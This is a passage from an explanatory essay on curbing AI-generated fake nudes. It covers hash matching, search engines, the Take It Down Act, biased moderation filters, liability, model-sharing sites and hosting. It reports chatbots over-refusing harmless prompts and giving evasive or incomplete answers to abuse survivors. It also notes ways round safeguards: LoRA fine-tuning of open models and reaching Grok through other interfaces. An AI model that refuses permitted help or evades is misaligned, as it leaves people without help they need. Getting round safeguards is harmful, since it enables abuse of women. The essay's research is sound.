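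Hash matching can spare a target some of these repeated requests. Two free services offer it. StopNCII is for adults, and Take It Down, from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), is for people who were under 18 in the picture. (NCMEC's service is separate from the Act and from the FTC's website, despite the shared name.)

The target selects a picture on her phone or computer. Software on the device turns it into a hash, a short code that can be used to identify copies of the picture, and only the hash leaves the device. The service passes the hash to participating platforms, which calculate hashes for pictures on their own sites and look for matches. If they find one, they can remove the copy or block the upload, and the target doesn't have to search for copies herself.

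An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so these systems mostly use perceptual hashes for pictures, which change little when the picture changes little. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. In each row it compares every square with the one to its right and records whether the left square is brighter. That gives eight answers in each of eight rows, or 64 in all. The distance between two hashes a and b is

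d(a, b) = the number of positions at which a and b differ.

Compressing or slightly recolouring a picture might change three or four of the 64 answers, so a platform that counts up to ten differences as a match will catch those copies. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 answers on average. If the answers behaved like coin tosses, only about one unrelated pair in 100 million would differ in ten or fewer. Real systems use longer hashes but work on the same principle.

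A new fake matches nothing on the list because a hash records the pattern of light and dark in a picture, not whose face is in it. If an abuser asks for a new pose in a different room, the new image's hash will differ from the old one as much as the hash of a stranger's photograph would. A nudified portrait may keep enough of the background to resemble the original, but the original is not on the list, and adding it would make platforms block the woman's ordinary portrait as well.

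The target also needs a copy of the picture to make a hash. Someone who took an intimate selfie already has the file, but someone whose face appears in a fake usually has to download it from where the abuser posted it and see the abuse again. She can't prepare a hash in advance either, because the picture doesn't exist yet.

Matching can reduce the work of getting pictures removed. Suppose an abuser makes 40 different pictures of one woman and posts each of them three times on each of five sites. Reporting all 600 posts would take her 100 hours at ten minutes each. If every site removes identical copies, as the Act intends, she has to report only 200 posts, which takes 33 hours. If all five sites use StopNCII's list, she has to submit only 40 hashes, which takes less than seven hours at the same rate. But the abuser can generate 40 new pictures in an afternoon, and she would have to repeat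 the process for those.

It is uncertain how well platforms match copies. In a trial for the 2024 audit, Li and colleagues posted the same picture twice from one X account and reported one copy. X left the other online. They also note that edits can defeat perceptual hashes. Meta told Indicator that it uses hashing both to remove identical copies and to stop new ones. The Act now requires "reasonable efforts" of this sort, but Orrick considers the phrase unclear. A platform might argue that an exact hash is enough to find "identical" copies, although an abuser could defeat it by cropping the picture. Branum (2025) warns more generally in *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* that the law's ambiguous requirements leave companies wide latitude.

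### What remains in search engines

Search engines can keep entries for pages that no longer exist. Shultz tested this in his audit of national parliaments in the European Union, after authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE. More than a month after the seizure, Google's index still contained 47 records from the site that matched politicians' names. According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), the researchers could find these records only through a custom search engine limited to a list of suspect sites, not through an ordinary Google search.

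A follow-up, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem among members of the European Parliament (MEPs). In late September, the researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and got results for 46 women and four men. Eight of the MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Leftover records affected 46 of the 50 MEPs. For 37, the index listed pages with no content that the researchers could find, and for 26 it listed pages from sites that had been closed, for instance by seizure. Some MEPs were in both groups. Results from CFAKE still came up for ten MEPs nearly four months after the site was seized.

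Some of these records may never have led to a picture, because operators also use politicians' names to attract visitors. An employer who Googles a woman's name may see none of them, but an opponent or a hostile journalist could run the researchers' search in minutes. A link between her name and a pornographic site can damage her even if the page is empty.

The right to erasure in European privacy law lets people ask for search results to be removed. Shultz and colleagues point out that, in practice, each request covers only one web address and one person. Each of the ten MEPs would therefore have to find and report entries for a site that no longer exists. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop all results for a domain once authorities have seized it. This would help everyone named there, including women who don't know they are named. It would also be easier to justify than most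 removals, because the authorities have already closed the site and nobody has to judge whether a picture is consensual.

The EU's rules set no fixed deadline for removing intimate fakes. Shultz and colleagues note that the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours.

### False requests and lawful speech

A short deadline may also lead platforms to remove lawful content. Pfefferkorn objects that the Act has no penalty for requests made in bad faith and doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal. By contrast, someone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can be liable for damages. Platforms are also protected from liability if they remove lawful content in good faith, according to the law firm Proskauer. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that the large fines add to the incentive to remove whatever people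 complain about.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that a request is valid and e the probability that the FTC penalises a platform for ignoring a valid one. The expected penalty for leaving the picture up is

q × e × $53,088.

Suppose the platform is 95 per cent sure that a request is false, so q is 0.05, and that e is only 0.01. The expected penalty is still about $27, much more than a platform earns from an ordinary post. Checking the request also takes staff time, so deleting the picture is the cheapest response unless the platform cares about its users' speech or its reputation.

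Pfefferkorn worries most about trans people, sex workers who publish consensual pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. Indicator quotes Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

Supporters see the Act as overdue. SWGfL's *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* (2026), from the British charity behind StopNCII, calls the removal duty a significant milestone, and Meta told Indicator that it had complied for several months before the deadline. The Michigan audit supports their case, because X's voluntary policy produced no removals. They can also point out that the duty covers only intimate images. A platform can refuse a request about an unflattering article, and even bikini pictures fall outside the Act's definition,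 as Pfefferkorn acknowledges. Delay can also do more harm than a mistaken removal, since a platform can restore a lawful picture later but can't recall a fake that thousands of people have saved.

The defence works better for political criticism than for consensual adult content. A platform can easily tell that an article about a politician is not an intimate image, but a sex worker's picture is one, so the platform has two days to decide whether she agreed to its publication. If it wrongly decides that she didn't, she loses income and has no right under the Act to appeal. An abuser could also impersonate her and use the form to get her pictures removed. Pfefferkorn still thinks the procedure could do a lot of good, and accepts that requests from the person pictured may be the only reliable way for a platform to know that an image is non-consensual.

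Stricter checks before removal would reduce false requests, but they would also burden genuine targets more. Requiring a passport or a sworn statement would deter some impostors, but also some women who are afraid to hand over their details. Checks after removal would burden targets less. A platform could take the picture down at once, tell the person who posted it without revealing who complained, and restore it if that person shows that everyone pictured had agreed. Congress could also penalise knowingly false requests, as copyright law does. A sex worker whose picture was falsely reported would still lose some income while she appealed, but most abusers who post fakes could not produce evidence of consent.

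## Automated filters that silence the people they are meant to protect

An automated filter checks every post or prompt without waiting for a complaint, so it can spare a target the work of reporting. But it can also remove what the target writes. Suppose Ms Hale, the teacher in the invented case, warns her colleagues by quoting the caption that appeared under the fake nude. A filter that catches the caption may also catch her warning, because both contain the abuser's words. False removal requests can also take down lawful posts, but a filter can do so without anyone filing a request.

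### Scores and thresholds

Most filters are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The simplest kind for an image generator looks for forbidden words in the user's request. Others turn the request or the finished picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculate how closely it resembles examples that people have labelled as harmful. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of safety tests for image generators, includes both kinds. Its word list has 21 terms for explicit pornography.

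Filters often score content from 0 to 1 and block everything above a threshold the operator chooses. *VLBiasBench* (2024), a collection of synthetic pictures, used a threshold of 0.8 for a nudity detector. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 0.7 for Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores comments for toxicity.

In an invented example, a platform checks 10,000 posts, 200 of them abusive:

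| Threshold | Abusive posts missed | Ordinary posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 490 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 49 |

A lower threshold lets less abuse through but removes more legitimate content, which is called over-blocking. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removes only 2 per cent of the ordinary posts, but 196 of its 356 removals are mistakes because ordinary posts are so much more common than abuse.

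Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let s be the probability that a post is abusive, m the harm of missing abuse and w the harm of a wrongful removal. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of s × m and removing it costs (1 − s) × w, so removal is better when

s > w/(w + m).

If missed abuse is three times as harmful as a wrongful removal, the threshold for removal should be 0.25. This only works if a score means the same thing for everyone. If harmless posts score 0.4 in one dialect and 0.1 in another, the filter will remove only those in the first dialect.

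### Why harmless posts resemble abuse

A classifier learns which features of a text tend to go with the label "abusive", and words are the easiest features to learn. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) notes that filters often flag statements such as "I'm gay" because people so often use such words as insults online. Someone who quotes a threat to report it repeats it word for word. A woman who describes an assault needs many of the same words for bodies and violence as a man who threatens one. Other people reclaim slurs against their own group, using them to express pride or friendship.

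*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) illustrates the problem with pairs of sentences from HateCheck, a published test. In one pair, the first sentence uses "queer" as an insult and the second says "We fought hard for queer rights." The four systems in the original HateCheck study judged only about 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that sells safety software, but this result comes from other researchers. The difference suggests that a classifier can learn that a rude word is often harmless if its training data contain enough harmless examples.

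More examples would not solve every case. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", first from an unknown adult and then from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The words are identical, so a filter that processes only the message must treat both alike.

### How an average hides a fourfold gap

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 2 per cent of most people's ordinary posts but 8 per cent of ordinary posts by a group that abusers often target. The group writes 5 per cent of the traffic. The overall error rate is

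0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 8% = 2.3%.

The filter wrongly removes 2.3 per cent of ordinary posts overall, which is close to the 2 per cent rate for most users, but members of the group lose posts four times as often as other users. In a million ordinary posts, it wrongly removes 4,000 by the group and 19,000 by everyone else. The group therefore has 17 per cent of the wrongful removals, although it writes only 5 per cent of the posts. If errors are independent, a member who posts 20 times a month has an 81 per cent chance of losing at least one harmless post, compared with 33 per cent for other users.

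The average can also lead engineers to choose the wrong fix. Reducing the group's rate to 2 per cent would bring the overall rate down to 2.0 per cent. Reducing everyone else's rate from 2 to 1.6 per cent would bring it down to 1.9, which looks better, but members of the group would lose as many posts as before and the gap would widen to fivefold.

### Dialect, word lists and removed accounts

Researchers have found gaps of this size in real classifiers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained one on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. They used vocabulary to estimate which tweets were in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. The classifier wrongly labelled 46.3 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared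 with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

The classifier's overall accuracy was 91.4 per cent, and it was more accurate on African American English (94.3 per cent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 per cent). This was because more than three quarters of all the tweets carried the label "offensive", and tweets in African American English carried it especially often, so a classifier that overused the label on them was usually right. Even separate accuracy figures for each group can hide over-blocking if they combine harmless tweets wrongly flagged with offensive tweets missed.

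Part of the problem was the labels. When Sap and colleagues drew raters' attention to a tweet's dialect, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the classifier had probably learned people's misreadings of the dialect along with the abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports the same kind of bias with five different datasets.

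Filters also shape what language models learn. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examines a huge collection of web pages built for training such models. The collection's creators had filtered it with a list of banned words, which removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities. A model trained on the remaining text learns from fewer harmless uses of those words, which could make any filter built on that model worse.

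*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, a 2021 paper by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, surveyed 909 American adults on whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Group | Content removed | Account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender respondents | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender respondents | 26% | 10% |
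| Conservatives | 34% | 21% |
| Political moderates | 25% | 10% |

Sixteen per cent of Black respondents had lost an account, compared with 10 per cent of white respondents, but the two groups did not differ significantly in content removals. A second survey asked what kinds of content had been removed. Conservatives more often described misinformation and other posts that broke the rules, while transgender people more often described posts that the site had classed as adult even though they seemed to follow its guidelines. One transgender respondent had lost pictures of their cats for "inappropriate sexual content".

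The researchers relied solely on what users reported to judge whether a post broke the rules. The survey also can't distinguish removals by filters from removals by human moderators, and over a fifth of those who lost content thought a volunteer moderator had removed it. It supports the claim that some groups lose more content better than it supports the claim that software is responsible.

### Filters for generative AI

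AI companies now run filters on what their models write as well as on what users post. Proebsting and colleagues ran about 568,000 texts through five moderation systems and identified which texts were about any of nine groups. They divided the rate of wrongful flags for texts about each group by the rate for all texts. In the invented example above, the ratio would be 8/2.3, or about 3.5. Most systems wrongly flagged text about at least one group at two or three times the overall rate, or gave it scores higher by a similar factor.

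Some of the affected groups were not marginalised. In the data chosen to resemble generative AI use, which included many film and television plots, Anthropic's system wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men. Part of the reason may be violent scenes, the most common theme among the wrongly flagged plots. But after the researchers adjusted for length, source and other identities, their results imply that mentioning women roughly doubled the odds of a wrongful flag in all three systems that give a yes-or-no answer, while mentioning men raised the odds by a third to slightly more than a half. The texts that mention women were not necessarily written by women, but some texts are both about and by them, such as a survivor's account of her own assault.

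The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. The systems tended to flag text about disability for self-harm and text about non-Christian religions for hate. OpenAI had trained its system on sentences that differ only in the identity word, and in a test using such sentences, it wrongly flagged none about women. It still flagged sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times the overall rate. The result for women did not hold for the full set of texts, so a filter can pass a test with swapped words and still wrongly flag a story.

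Newer systems based on language models were supposed to understand context better. Chance and Chang tested eight of them on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than free-standing posts. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only with extra instructions. Agreement with the community was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. The general-purpose models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current ones may do better.

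More capable systems do not necessarily narrow the gaps between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems could tell hateful sentences from harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and Hindi in Latin script, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

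### When a chatbot refuses to answer

Over-blocking by a chatbot usually takes the form of a refusal. Researchers measure it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the share that a model refuses is its over-refusal rate. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. For example, a good model would answer a question about how to kill a frozen computer program but refuse one about how to kill a colleague. OR-Bench collects borderline prompts that merely resemble dangerous requests.

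Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both tests and two others on 21 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They also measured harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that led to an unsafe answer. On OR-Bench:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
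| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models. Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better model can reduce both, as Qwen's results illustrate.

The breakdown by group comes mainly from a third test, ToxiGen. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average. A slightly older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The results are grouped by who the prompts mention, not by who is asking, and survivors of abuse are not one of the groups. None of the 21 models is a current frontier model. Lipphardt et al. (2026) also found that chatbots' web interfaces consistently apply more restrictive moderation, so published tests can understate what users experience.

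A survivor may have to mention rape, threats or nude pictures to explain what she needs. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT's moderation system flags real therapy transcripts, describes guardrails that restrict talk of trauma and abuse. There seems to be no published figure for how often chatbots refuse survivors who ask for help or for a story or memoir about abuse.

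Incomplete or evasive answers may be a bigger problem than refusals for people seeking help. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) evaluated chatbots' answers to survivors' questions and found that many omitted critical information or essential safety warnings. Such answers would pass an over-refusal test. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that one form of evasion, asking the user for clarification, was concentrated in conversations where the user's identity was stated explicitly. If this extends to survivors, a woman who explains her situation could get a less direct answer than one who doesn't.

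There is even less evidence on image generators that refuse ordinary pictures of women. Such refusals are likely wherever a nudity filter is strict. In its study of Grok, the Center for Countering Digital Hate defined sexualised images to include people in swimwear. That definition is defensible for the study, but a company that used it as a filter would block holiday pictures. The nearest figures are for models that describe pictures. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused questions about 50.8 per cent of Asian people and 35.4 per cent of Black people, while four of the six models refused at most 2.2 per cent for any ethnic group. Frequent refusals were therefore avoidable in that task, but the figures do not show whether the same is true for pictures of women or for image generators.

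### The case against looser filters

The people who lose posts to filters are often the people abusers target, so raising every threshold would reduce over-blocking but also weaken their protection. Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters silence people and fail to protect them for the same reason: a system that relies on vocabulary flags harmless speech in an unfamiliar dialect and also misses abuse in it. Making the system less sensitive to that dialect restores some of its speakers' posts but exposes them to more abuse.

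Chatbots that rarely refuse can also do harm. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) gave six systems the same 1,600 prompts about abuse by intimate partners. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 per cent of them, while four other systems refused fewer than 1 per cent. The answers repeatedly contained excuses that researchers recognise from perpetrators, such as playing down the injury or shifting responsibility. A victim who read such an answer might have been better off with a refusal. Women may already be less protected than some other groups, since *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models complied most often with harmful prompts that targeted men or women.

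This is a good argument against loosening filters generally, but not against making them more accurate. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic sentences while relying less on signs of African American English. It wrongly flagged substantially fewer sentences in the dialect and detected hate speech almost as well.

### Context, checks by group and appeals

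A more accurate filter would need information about who is speaking to whom, and why. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems' instructions, which improved results for four systems and worsened them for two. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most. Its average score for reclaimed posts fell by 0.13, but its score for derogatory posts also fell by 0.06, making real abuse more likely to get through.

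Even with perfect knowledge of the context, disagreements would remain. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of the affected communities to judge the same kinds of posts. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Personal filters could accommodate these differences, but users would have to do the work of setting them. Using context also reduces privacy, because a platform can consider that someone is transgender or a survivor only if it knows.

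Checking errors separately for each group requires no new technology, but a random sample is a poor way to do it. With the invented filter, a sample of 500 ordinary posts would include about 25 by the group, with only two of them wrongly removed. An auditor needs a separate, larger sample from the group, and also has to count missed abuse, because a filter that can't process a language may flag nothing in it and so wrongly remove nothing. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when auditors count only false positives.

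Appeals can correct individual mistakes and occasionally draw attention to a rule. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes how the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, invited public comments in 2022 on the removal of two transgender users' Instagram posts that showed them shirtless. But the person whose post the filter removed normally has to file the appeal. Haimson and colleagues point out that resisting such decisions is a burden, since marginalised people have to work harder for the same access.

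Appeals don't close the gap between groups unless the group with more errors also appeals more often. If a fifth of all wrongly removed posts in the invented example are successfully appealed, the error rates fall from 8 and 2 per cent to 6.4 and 1.6, still a fourfold difference. The group with the higher rate has to file 800 appeals per million posts on the platform to get that result, which is about 133 hours of unpaid work at ten minutes each. Restored posts may also come back too late to matter, for instance if they warned about an abuser.

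A platform could take over much of this work by having staff review borderline posts before it removes them and restoring similar posts when an appeal succeeds. Neither measure helps someone whose question a chatbot has refused. She has no post to restore, and if she needs advice that evening, she will probably reword the question or give up.

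## Putting the work on model makers and platforms

A woman who locks her account, files removal requests or appeals against a filter is doing work that a company could often do with less effort. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that, to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If a railway can stop its sparks from burning crops by fitting a €100 guard, while the farmers along the line would have to leave €10,000 worth of land unplanted, the railway should pay for the fires, because it will then fit the guard.

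AI-generated harassment is an extreme case because one company's default can replace precautions by millions of people. Suppose 10 million people have public photographs on a platform with an AI image editor, and abusers would use it to make 50,000 fake nudes a year. If everyone spends ten minutes a year on settings, that takes about 1.7 million hours. If those settings prevent a fifth of the fakes, that is 167 hours of work for each fake prevented. Twenty staff working full-time on a safeguard would spend about 36,000 hours a year. If the safeguard prevents three fifths of the fakes, that is 1.2 hours for each. These numbers are invented, but the company would still spend less time per prevented fake than users would, even if its safeguard took a hundred times as long.

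The abuser could prevent the harm at no cost by not making the picture. But holding him liable only works if someone can identify him and he has the money to pay.

The principle is harder to apply when several companies contribute. Making and sharing a fake nude may require a model, an app, a server, a payment system and a site to post it on, and each company can argue that another could have stopped it more cheaply. How much a company can prevent depends largely on how easily an abuser can replace what it provides. One careful model maker prevents little if the abuser can choose among a hundred models, but a hosting company that serves most nudification sites could prevent a lot.

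Liability can also lead a company to refuse harmless requests, much as it can lead platforms to remove lawful posts, and the calculation should include those refusals. If the safeguard in the example refused 5 million harmless edits a year, and each refusal took two minutes of someone's time, preventing one fake would take nearly seven hours instead of 1.2. That is still far below 167 hours, but the comparison would be less favourable if the refusals silenced people instead of delaying them.

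Companies can pass their costs on to users through higher prices or fewer features, but each user then bears only a small share. Divided among 10 million users, 36,000 hours of work is about 13 seconds each, while one target can easily spend 100 hours on removal requests. The case for putting the work on companies is weaker for small developers, who can't afford a safety team. Strict liability might leave image generation to a few large companies.

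### Which companies the law reaches

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-generated NCII, and identified eleven types with five roles. They also read the Take It Down Act and 63 American state laws to see which of these technologies the laws cover.

| Role | Technologies | American laws that cover it |
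|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, models, apps and other interfaces | Tennessee, Arkansas, Texas, Minnesota |
| Distribution | Social media, messaging, dedicated deepfake sites | Take It Down Act, California, New York |
| Discovery | Forums for deepfake makers, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | None |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host models and code, cloud and sign-in services | None |
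| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | None |

Only five of the 63 state laws explicitly target technology companies. Nearly all the others target individuals who make, request or share the images. A Minnesota law passed in May 2026, after the count, bars anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify pictures with it.

Small differences in wording affect who has to act. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such material, while Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a developer who lacked reasonable safeguards if someone has used the tool to make it. An unused nudification app could therefore break the law only in Tennessee, while a general-purpose image generator with weak safeguards could break it only in Arkansas, once someone has used it to make such material.

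The table covers only laws written for intimate deepfakes, but older laws can also apply to some of the same companies. For example, San Francisco's city attorney announced in 2025 that the office had shut down ten nudification websites.

### Training data

A model maker can remove sexual pictures from the training data before anyone uses the model. The early nudification app DeepNude illustrates why this might work. It could not undress men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women.

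Large general-purpose models are harder to limit in this way. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate child sexual abuse material after their makers had filtered the training data. One likely reason is that a model can combine things it has learned separately. Filtering is also harder for pictures of adults. Companies can compare pictures of children with databases of known illegal material, but as Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, a picture of an adult doesn't show whether she consented. To be safe, a company has to remove lawful nudes as well.

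If the model is open-weight, users can put back what the maker removed. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model consists largely of big grids of numbers, and LoRA leaves each original grid W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. The user trains only B and A, which takes far less memory than training W. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that 20 pictures of a person, about 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer can be enough for this training. Filtering an open model's training data is therefore better at stopping casual users than determined ones.

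### Refusing sexual edits

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every request and every finished picture, and users can't remove the check. It can refuse to undress anyone who looks like a real person. This is probably the cheapest safeguard for a large company, but it has to be thorough. Ding and colleagues cite a Wired report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. They also note that when X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and mobile app. A check on the model itself would have applied there too.

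Refusals do nothing about companies that sell nudification. Ding and Suresh describe nearly 200 programs built for that purpose, many of them on open face-swapping models. They found that most of the safety methods in a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology assume a well-meaning company with malicious users. Blocking forbidden words works only on written prompts, but users of these programs often just upload a photograph. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful output, has little purpose when the system is built to produce it.

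Labels are no better, because much of the harm in a fake nude doesn't depend on anyone believing it's real. A label can stop viewers from believing that a politician took a bribe, but many of these programs already mark their output as fake, and the pictures still humiliate the women in them.

### Asking the person pictured

Refusing every sexual edit of a real person also stops adults who want such pictures of themselves. A company could instead require the consent of the person pictured. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, already forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. But Hawkins and colleagues examined descriptions of models built to depict real people and found that none mentioned consent. They recommend that sites demand evidence of consent before hosting such a model.

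Without that check, the target has to do the work. Civitai, another model-sharing site, let users offer payment for models of particular people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some of these offers that only non-sexual images were allowed, with instructions for the person concerned to request removal. She could do so only if she knew that a stranger had offered to pay for a model of her.

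A stricter system might require a live selfie from the person pictured and compare it with the uploaded photograph. This would put the work on people who want sexual pictures instead of everyone who might appear in one. But the company would have to process people's faces, and a violent partner could force someone to take the selfie.

### Model-sharing sites

Hawkins and colleagues measured how many models of real people were available. On Civitai, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with about 14.9 million downloads. They then labelled 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 were designed to depict real people, and 96 per cent of those depicted women.

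Download counts do not show how many victims there were or how many images were made, because many people may never have made a sexual picture with the model they downloaded, while others may have made thousands. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1 per cent "nude". But uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. Its rules applied to the sample pictures on the site, so an uploader could advertise a model with clothed pictures, and people who downloaded it could then make sexual ones. Not all the women depicted were celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

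Banning the most active uploaders would help a little. One person had uploaded 975 of the models, but about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one each. Checks before publication look more promising. Civitai prohibited photorealistic models of children and said publicly that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no photorealistic models of minors on the site.

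In spring 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, including private individuals. This protected women who had never heard of the site, but users copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Ding and colleagues. The ban still inconvenienced some people looking for such models. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 4chan user who complained that July about being unable to find models of two famous women.

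In a later count covering eight sites up to May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 models that openly advertised uses the sites prohibit or restrict, of which 935 were for depicting real people. The 935 doesn't show a fall from the earlier count of 34,439, because Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords such as "nudify" and would miss a model listed only under a woman's name.

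They also found that sites which copy one another's models undermine bans. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, many of its models appeared on CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy. Overall, 12 per cent of the models remained available after their original sites had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports a similar problem on a platform used by 4chan members, where 63 per cent of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. It concludes that sites should focus on preventing publication, because deletion comes too late.

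The archive is vulnerable, though, because it stores many of its files on Hugging Face, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could compare new uploads with files that other sites have banned. Exact hashes would suit this task, because archivists want faithful copies. They would also work without a description of the model, which four fifths of the archive's repositories lacked. Someone could defeat the check by altering a few numbers in the file, but it would take few resources and targets would not have to report anything.

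### App stores, advertising, search and payments

Most customers find nudification services through large companies. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women or put them in minimal clothing. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, though presumably not always for that purpose. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. They could have found the apps earlier by testing each image editor with a sample photograph before listing it.

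App stores can also influence companies whose apps they don't want to remove. Apple privately threatened to drop Grok over sexualised deepfakes, NBC News reported in April 2026. It is unclear how much the threat contributed to X's restrictions.

Advertising brings in many of the other customers. Journalists have documented thousands of advertisements for nudification apps on Instagram. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned such apps. Two thirds of these included a referral link that could earn the poster free credits. In October 2025 the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms so that it could end rewards and cancel credits, and mentions fell sharply. This evidence comes from only one app, and some users switched to others, but it suggests much of the promotion depends on rewards.

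Sellers of nudification apps can reach users through search engines without paying for ads. In an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, searches for "nudify", "deepnude" and "undress app" on Google, Bing and Yahoo each led to at least one nudification app within the first 20 results. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the search companies to steer users away from these tools and payment companies to stop serving their sellers. Some sellers can switch to cryptocurrency, but the extra trouble of paying with it may deter a teenager acting on impulse.

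Hosting is more concentrated. The publication Indicator examined 85 nudification websites and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 53 let users sign in through Google. If Amazon and Cloudflare refused to serve such sites, nearly three quarters of the 85 would have to find another provider. MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users and was then the best-known deepfake site, closed in May 2025 after an unnamed provider stopped serving it.

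Hosting and payment companies can act with little effort, but they are badly placed to judge individual pictures. A hosting company can usually only cut off a whole site, and a payment company may find it easier to drop all adult businesses than to check which ones are lawful. These companies are best placed to act against services whose stated purpose is nudification, because doing so doesn't require judging individual pictures.

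### Detecting images without a report

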